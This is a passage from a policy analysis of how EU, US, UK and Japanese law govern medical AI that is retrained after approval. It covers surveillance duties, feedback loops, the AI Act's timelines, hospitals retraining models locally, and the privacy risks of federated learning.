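Article 25 will also require the supplier to agree in writing with the device maker on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. The duty covers general-purpose models even if they are open source, and a breach can lead to a fine. It is therefore stronger than the voluntary file the FDA has proposed for model developers, although the Act does not expressly require the supplier to keep an old version available.

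### Surveillance, incidents and feedback loops

The MDR's monitoring rules are more demanding than the FDA's general ones. Article 83 requires makers to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a device's life. Article 84 and Annex III require a surveillance plan with "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefits and risks. The sepsis alarm's maker could choose monthly sensitivity as its indicator and 75% as its threshold. The law prescribes neither, so another maker could propose a weaker indicator, such as the number of complaints. Its notified body would then have to decide whether that was enough.

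Makers of Class I devices write a surveillance report under Article 85 and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires a fuller periodic safety update report for higher classes, at least every two years for Class IIa and every year for Classes IIb and III. It must include the conclusions on benefits and risks, sales figures and an estimate of how many patients the device was used on. The notified body evaluates each report on a Class III device, while the maker of a Class IIb alarm only has to make the report available to that body.

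A faulty update can go unnoticed in an annual report. If three quarterly versions of the alarm had a sensitivity of 80% and one had 70%, the average for the year would be 77.5%, above the 75% threshold. The maker should therefore report results for each version.

The MDR also defines an incident more broadly than US law defines a malfunction. Its definition includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, which fits a fall in sensitivity. Makers must report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within ten and a serious public health threat within two. Article 88 also requires them to report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents, such as sepsis that the device missed but staff caught in time. Makers still have to distinguish a real decline in performance from the effects of successful treatment.

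Article 72 of the AI Act requires similar monitoring, which makers can include in their MDR plans. According to MDCG, the main addition is that makers must analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. This could matter a great deal in hospitals, where one model can make another less accurate, as in the Mount Sinai simulation. The Act also requires hospitals to monitor the systems they use and, where relevant, tell the maker about problems, whereas US hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions.

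Article 73 on serious incidents adds little for medical devices, because makers still report deaths and injuries under the MDR. Under the AI Act, they must report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An alarm that missed far more cases in one ethnic group than in others might be reportable if the difference amounted to unlawful discrimination.

Article 15 requires makers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. The requirement fits the hypothetical ECMO model, whose low survival estimates were self-fulfilling.

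The sepsis alarm's feedback loop starts when successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms. A narrow reading of Article 15 might not cover this step, because the warnings themselves are not biased, but the scores of a model retrained on those records are clearly biased outputs. The maker would have a good case that it had addressed the loop if it recorded which patients' care an alert had changed and kept some records from before the alarm was introduced.

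### Defining an acceptable update in radiology

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on PCCPs defines how much a model must improve or decline before the change matters. González and colleagues identified this gap in their study of radiology AI that changes over its life. They do not propose a single pass mark for updates. Instead, they would have the maker define the test before approval, including:

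- measures of performance, robustness and risk that matter for the clinical use
- the weight of each measure, and what happens if some improve while others get worse
- how to collect test cases and keep them separate from training data
- how to handle a version that is better for some patients or findings and worse for others
- the size of change that counts as substantial, and the statistical test for it.

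Here is an invented example of why the weights matter, for a model that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Large clots found | 144 of 160 (90%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Small clots found | 28 of 40 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| All clots found | 172 of 200 (86%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |

The new version finds more clots overall but misses four more of the small ones. Radiologists rarely need help to see a large clot, so the old version might be more useful to them. If the maker decided how much to weight small and large clots only after seeing these results, it could justify releasing either version.

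González and colleagues would also make radiologists central to monitoring. Each hospital would keep its own test set, radiologists would correct the model's errors as they worked, and the hospital would suspend the model if it made clear mistakes. Standard report templates would make these corrections usable for retraining and keep labelling more consistent. The maker would have to plan for changes to the templates, and a template may leave no place for something a radiologist wants to record.

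Monitoring by users works better for scans than for sepsis, because a radiologist can look at the same image as the model and often see the error at once. But González and colleagues warn that by the time a hospital has detected a decline in the model's performance, it may have to withdraw the product until an update is ready. A maker that tests candidate updates regularly could shorten that interruption.

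### When the AI Act applies to devices

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year because standards and national authorities were not ready. Unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR, this regulation is already law. It leaves the first subparagraph and the exception in Article 43(4) of the AI Act unchanged.

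| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force. |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission rules that limit overlapping duties |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
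| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties apply to medical devices. |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 43, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they have no effect on medical devices until the classification rules apply in August 2028. Until then, a maker cannot rely on Article 43(4) to avoid MDR approval of changes.

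The designation of notified bodies could become a bottleneck for adaptive devices. The Omnibus lists technical codes for the types of AI that each body is competent to assess, including a separate one for systems that "learn from their environment". A body experienced with locked scan-reading software may therefore need another code before it can assess a device that learns in use.

Devices on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The MDCG had advised that each unit counts separately, so units sold after the deadline would have to comply. Under the Omnibus's explanatory text, however, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model.

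The exemption gives makers a reason not to retrain. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Omnibus does not specify which design changes end it. If quarterly retraining counts as a significant change, the sepsis alarm would lose its exemption with its first new version after the deadline, while a competitor that let its model drift would keep the exemption. The 2020 guidance on older devices partly supports this strict reading because it treats algorithm changes as significant. A better rule would let a device keep its exemption after retraining if its inputs, architecture and purpose stay the same and it passes fixed tests. The Commission could adopt that interpretation in its guidelines.

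Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the model is unchanged, so the advantage of leaving it unchanged would last only two years. This deadline may cover alarms sold to many public hospitals, depending on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

### The proposal to revise the device regulation

In December 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The AI Act's main requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, and EU lawmakers have to incorporate them into the product's own legislation. Articles 15, 43(4), 72 and 73 would therefore stop applying directly to the sepsis alarm.

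The proposal would also introduce predetermined change control plans into the MDR. A maker could then agree on planned changes with its notified body under the MDR, without relying on the MDCG's interpretation. This would remove much of the uncertainty about quarterly retraining, though the notified body would still have to decide how specific a plan must be.

Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the proposal as of December 2026. The Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July, moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. For devices, it took the narrower step of letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties if device law gives equivalent or better protection. That power covers Article 15 but not Articles 43, 72 or 73.

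MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, argues that simpler rules with less administrative work would help everyone concentrate on the greatest risks and identify real safety problems sooner. It points out that notified bodies would still audit companies every year and approve substantial changes in advance. This argument is persuasive where two laws require the same document, but weaker for a gradual decline in accuracy, which an annual audit can easily miss if nobody has collected the right data.

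The consumer-protection argument for keeping the AI Act is that general device rules leave gaps. MDCG acknowledges that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. For example, the MDR has no equivalent of Article 15's rule on feedback loops and does not expressly require makers to study how AI systems affect each other. Patients cannot check for these problems themselves, and a hospital may not know that a product has learned from records that its own alerts distorted.

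The Omnibus's approach to machinery suggests a compromise for medical devices. It requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements, including those on monitoring and incidents, to machinery law by August 2028. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices and added the proposed change control plans, makers could follow one set of rules without patients losing protection. Moving devices to Section B before those provisions were ready would leave a gap in protection.

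### The United Kingdom and Japan

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, and approved bodies do much of the work that notified bodies do in the EU. The MHRA agreed on guiding principles for predetermined change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023, and proposed bringing such plans into UK device law. The specialist whom McGarry and colleagues interviewed said approval of changes was too slow to keep up with software updates and "not ideal for continuous learning products". In a memorandum on the EU proposal, the UK government says it still intends to introduce new premarket rules, broadly aligned with international principles. EU reforms could affect the UK sooner, because they would apply in Northern Ireland and could reach Great Britain through CE-marked devices. A maker could then sell the same retrained alarm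 in both markets under its EU plan.

Japan has had a legal route for planned changes since 2020, more than two years before Congress wrote PCCPs into US law. Under the scheme, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), a maker submits a change plan for review. Once the authorities confirm the plan, the maker can carry out each planned change by notifying the authorities, without applying for a new approval. The notifications give the regulator a record of every planned update, whereas under a US PCCP the evidence normally stays in the maker's files. Little seems to have been published on how many AI devices have used the scheme or how their updates performed, so it is not yet clear from Japan's longer experience whether planned changes keep models accurate.

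## Models adapted separately at each hospital

Rules on planned changes mostly assume that one new version replaces the old one everywhere. But a hospital can adjust the sepsis alarm to its own patients. If all 40 US hospitals that use it did so every quarter, the maker would have to account for 160 new versions a year, each used at a single hospital.

### Three ways to fit a model to a hospital

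An alarm that catches 80% of sepsis cases and also sounds for 10% of other patients would be correct about one time in five at a hospital where 3% of admissions involve sepsis. If only 1% of admissions did, about one alarm in 13 would be correct, and nurses may start to ignore it.

The simplest remedy is to raise the alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Another is recalibration, which corrects the risk scores using two numbers, a and b, estimated from local patients:

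ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. If the two hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, b is 1 and a is about −1.12, which divides the odds by about three. A score of 20% then becomes 7.5%. Recalibration keeps patients in the same risk order, so if the alarm sounds at a fixed score, recalibrating has the same effect as moving the threshold.

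Fully retraining a model on local records can change how it ranks patients. For instance, if a hospital measures lactate in every emergency patient, the model might learn that a lactate test there is unrelated to how worried the doctor is.

Model performance varies between hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used records from 179 US hospitals to test how well models that predict death transfer between hospitals. The median AUC at the new hospital was 0.80, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. Calibration was worse, with a median slope of 0.85 instead of the ideal 1.

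Adapting a model to local patients can improve its performance. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) tested a ready-made COVID-19 screening model at other English hospital trusts unchanged, with an adjusted threshold, and after retraining on local patients. Retraining worked best, with average AUCs between 0.87 and 0.93.

A model fitted to particular hospitals can perform worse elsewhere. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US institutions. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two but 0.82 at a third. The model could identify where an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one institution than at the other, so identifying the source raised its AUC without improving its ability to detect pneumonia. Dayan and colleagues (2021) compared models trained at single hospitals with one trained jointly across 20 institutions to predict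 how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. The joint model's average AUC was 16% higher across the participating sites, and it generalized 38% better to other sites' patients. The single-site models were trained only on local patients, so a good shared model adapted to one hospital would probably lose less performance elsewhere.

### Evidence, adverse events and small hospitals

The maker's results from its eight test hospitals describe the shared version, so they are weak evidence about a version that another hospital has retrained. That hospital may have too few cases to produce better evidence. A small hospital with 1,500 admissions a year has about 45 sepsis cases. If its version caught 36 of them, the true sensitivity could be from about 66% to 89%, even if the hospital used that version all year. Small hospitals have the fewest cases for retraining or testing, although they may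 differ most from the large hospitals that supplied the training data.

Separate versions also make adverse events harder to interpret. If three hospitals use the same version, a death after a missed alarm at each could reveal a fault in that version. If each hospital has retrained its copy, the deaths may have three unrelated causes, or all three copies may have inherited one fault. Investigators can't distinguish these cases unless each report identifies the local version and the shared version it came from. Pooling results by version would help ECRI monitor quarterly updates, but hospitals' results can't be combined this way when each hospital uses a different version.

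A change control plan can include local changes, but the FDA then has to judge the procedure for making versions it will never see. This works well for thresholds, because the maker can measure sensitivity and false alarms at every setting a hospital is allowed to choose. However, nobody can list every retrained version in advance. The maker could require each one to pass a test on records from several hospitals, but a version that fits its own hospital well may do worse on other hospitals' patients. The test can therefore catch gross failures but cannot show which version is best for a particular ward.

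### When a US hospital becomes a manufacturer

A hospital that adapts the alarm within the maker's instructions remains a user. The clearest statement of this is in a 2011 FDA rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices. Under that rule, a buyer that configures the software according to its labelling, original design and validation is not a manufacturer, but one that modifies it beyond the maker's specifications is. Lawyers argued in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* in 2023 that the same reasoning applies to other medical software. On that view, choosing a threshold from the permitted range is ordinary use, while retraining the alarm against the instructions makes the hospital a manufacturer.

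Doctors have more freedom. eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* exempts licensed practitioners from registration if they make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". The FDA's 2022 policy on device software does not consider these doctors manufacturers, so they need no marketing submission. Colleagues in the same group practice, including a telehealth network, may also use the software. The exemption ends if the doctor promotes the software for general use by other doctors.

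A hospital could argue that the exemption covers it because it is a large group practice. Lawyers writing in Health Law Advisor doubt this, because the exemption leaves the oversight of doctors to state medical boards, and those boards do not review software written by a hospital's engineers. Some states also forbid corporations to practise medicine. The hospital's best reply is that a telehealth network can be larger than many hospitals. The lawyers' reading is more persuasive for an alarm that a team of data scientists builds for every ward than for a model that one doctor builds for her own clinic.

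The FDA has asserted authority over hospitals before, for example when they cleaned and reused single-use devices. But in March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the agency's rule on tests that laboratories develop for their own use, treating those tests as professional services rather than devices. A hospital could make the same argument about its own model, but the argument would be weaker because the device statute has specific provisions on software.

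A hospital that counts as a manufacturer must meet the FDA's general controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include registration, device listing, adverse event reporting and the quality system rules. The hospital would have to report malfunctions, which it doesn't have to do as a user. Its sepsis alarm would probably also need its own clearance.

Local adaptation may be an issue for many hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 55% said they had self-developed models, compared with 29% of those using generative AI. The researchers think most of these self-developed models are modified commercial products, for example with new prompts. The survey also covers scheduling and billing tools, so it does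 not show how many of the models are medical devices.

### Decision support outside device law

Some hospital software is not a device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions that Congress set for this exemption:

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
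- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The sepsis alarm fails this test because it gives a specific diagnosis and staff have too little time to check its reasoning. FDA confirmed at a town hall in March, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software is a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff.

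The January guidance relaxed the third condition. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device law. This policy also covers a single risk score where one is appropriate. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse the policy. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade group, asks the FDA to make it permanent.

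Time pressure still matters, but there is no sharp cutoff. The guidance treats predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device function. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA told the town hall that some predictions of harm within 24 hours can pass the test, and that use in acute care does not by itself determine the result. He also said that software based on a large language model can qualify if professionals can review the basis for its advice.

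FDA law does not limit how often a hospital retrains software that qualifies for the exemption. But an update can turn exempt software into a device. One example in the guidance is software that estimates the risk of death in the 90 days and the year after a lung transplant, to help with planning before surgery. If a hospital added near real-time measurements and used the software to decide on immediate treatment, the software would become a device. A smaller update can also weaken the claim to exemption. The FDA recommends giving professionals a plain description of the training data and test results, and local retraining soon makes the old description wrong.

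### In-house devices and modified AI systems in the EU

Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital can make and use its own device on a non-industrial scale without the usual conformity assessment, if it meets safety and quality standards. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* notes that the exemption also covers modifying existing devices. The hospital must publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use, and it must not transfer the device to another legal entity. The MDR has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

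The hospital must also show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs. This is difficult for a retrained alarm because the original alarm is on the market. The hospital would need evidence that the original performs inadequately on its patients, and a small hospital may have too few cases to provide it. Without the exemption, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities under Article 16 if its change may affect the device's compliance.

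Similarly, under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the party with a maker's duties. The original maker is no longer the provider of that version but must give the hospital information and reasonable technical help. A hospital that makes only the local changes described in the maker's plan remains a user.

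On a literal reading, a hospital that qualifies for the MDR's in-house exemption could also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Act's product rules treat a medical device as high-risk only if it needs outside assessment, which an in-house device does not. The duties would still apply if the system appears on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

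| What the hospital does | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a threshold within the maker's instructions | User | User |
| Retrains a purchased alarm beyond the instructions | Probably a manufacturer | Manufacturer, unless the in-house exemption applies |
| Builds an alarm for its own wards | Probably a manufacturer | Exempt from the usual assessment if no equivalent product meets its patients' needs |
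| Supplies its alarm to a separately owned hospital | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, with no in-house exemption |
| Builds a tool to estimate risk in the year after a transplant | FDA unlikely to enforce device law if the other conditions are met | Probably a device, but may qualify for the in-house exemption |

The EU exemption gives hospitals a clearer way to build their own models, while the US exemption lets doctors share more kinds of decision support without becoming regulated manufacturers. Neither exemption guarantees that anyone outside the hospital will test a local version.

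### How many hospitals check their models

Local testing is becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after installation.

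Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show how good the tests were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a survey question that counts tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital in a large chain could answer yes because of tests on the chain's data. Those data are useful if every hospital in the chain runs the same version of the model, but much less useful if each runs its own version.

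Maintenance is expensive even for rich hospitals. The chief AI officer of the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest US hospital systems, reports that the costs of clinical AI are "far higher" than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care* warns that the work of adapting and monitoring models could discourage smaller hospitals from using them, and suggests a network of outside experts to help.

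Hospitals want vendors to do more of this work. In August 2026 the American Hospital Association again asked the FDA for risk-based vendor standards. It also asked the agency to address the incentives and infrastructure that hold back testing. Doctors are also affected, because they act on the output. The American Medical Association has proposed separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organizations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

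Health Data Management reports that Schabacker of ECRI advises buyers to ask for something like a nutrition label describing the patients in a model's training and test data, and to ask which comparable hospitals use the product. Buyers of adaptive models should also ask which version those hospitals run, since good results elsewhere may come from a different version. A contract could also require the vendor to log every local change, supply software for testing the adapted model, and keep the shared version available as a fallback. The vendor is better placed to build these tools, though only the hospital can supply the diagnoses needed for testing.

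### Federated learning

Hospitals can also learn from each other's patients through federated learning, which keeps the records on site. In federated averaging, a method that McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, the vendor sends the current model to every hospital, receives each one's retrained parameters and averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more records:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

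Here w₁ is the first hospital's value for a parameter, n₁ is its number of records, and K is the number of hospitals. The vendor sends the average back, and the process repeats for many rounds. If the weight for lactate is 0.30 at a hospital with 10,000 admissions and 0.60 at one with 2,000, the average is 0.35. The smaller hospital gets a model that mostly reflects the larger one's patients. It could adapt that model locally, but this would again create separate versions.

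Adapting the model separately at each hospital reduces several privacy problems. The vendor does not need a central archive of old records, so a breach of its systems exposes less, and the data it receives is easier to limit to what it needs. The hospital still needs a legal basis for the training and a contract with the vendor that allows it.

The updates can reveal patients' data. In a simple risk score trained on one patient at a time, the change to each parameter is proportional to the model's error multiplied by the patient's value for that input. If the model gave a 20% risk to a patient who had sepsis, the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. With a lactate level of 4 and a heart rate of 120, the update would contain −0.8 for the constant term, −3.2 for lactate and −96 for heart rate. Dividing the last two by the first gives the patient's exact lactate level and heart rate, and the minus sign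 shows that the patient had sepsis.

Averaging over thousands of patients hides individual values in such a simple model. Large neural networks are harder to protect. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images from updates computed on small batches. Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2023) found that earlier attacks were impractical under more realistic training conditions, but they built one that worked under those conditions. Small hospitals face more risk because each update reflects fewer patients. Like a trained model, an update that reveals a patient's record could count as PHI or personal data.

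Hospitals can add random noise to their updates, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. They can also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the vendor see only the sum of all the updates. But the vendor then cannot tell from the updates alone which hospital is making the shared model worse, for example by labelling every infection as sepsis.

Testing is also harder without central records. Each hospital can run the old and new versions on its own test patients and report the numbers of cases caught, cases missed and false alarms. Adding these gives the correct overall sensitivity, provided every hospital defines sepsis in the same way. The vendor cannot check that without seeing charts. It also cannot calculate the overall AUC from each hospital's AUC, because the overall AUC also compares patients at different hospitals. Anyone investigating a cluster of missed cases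 might have to request access to records at 40 hospitals.

The vendor could keep a few hospitals out of training and collect their records centrally for testing. This would also meet the FDA's recommendation to test on sites that supplied no training data. Those hospitals would have to share identifiable or carefully coded records, so federated learning would reduce the patient data that leaves hospitals but not eliminate it.
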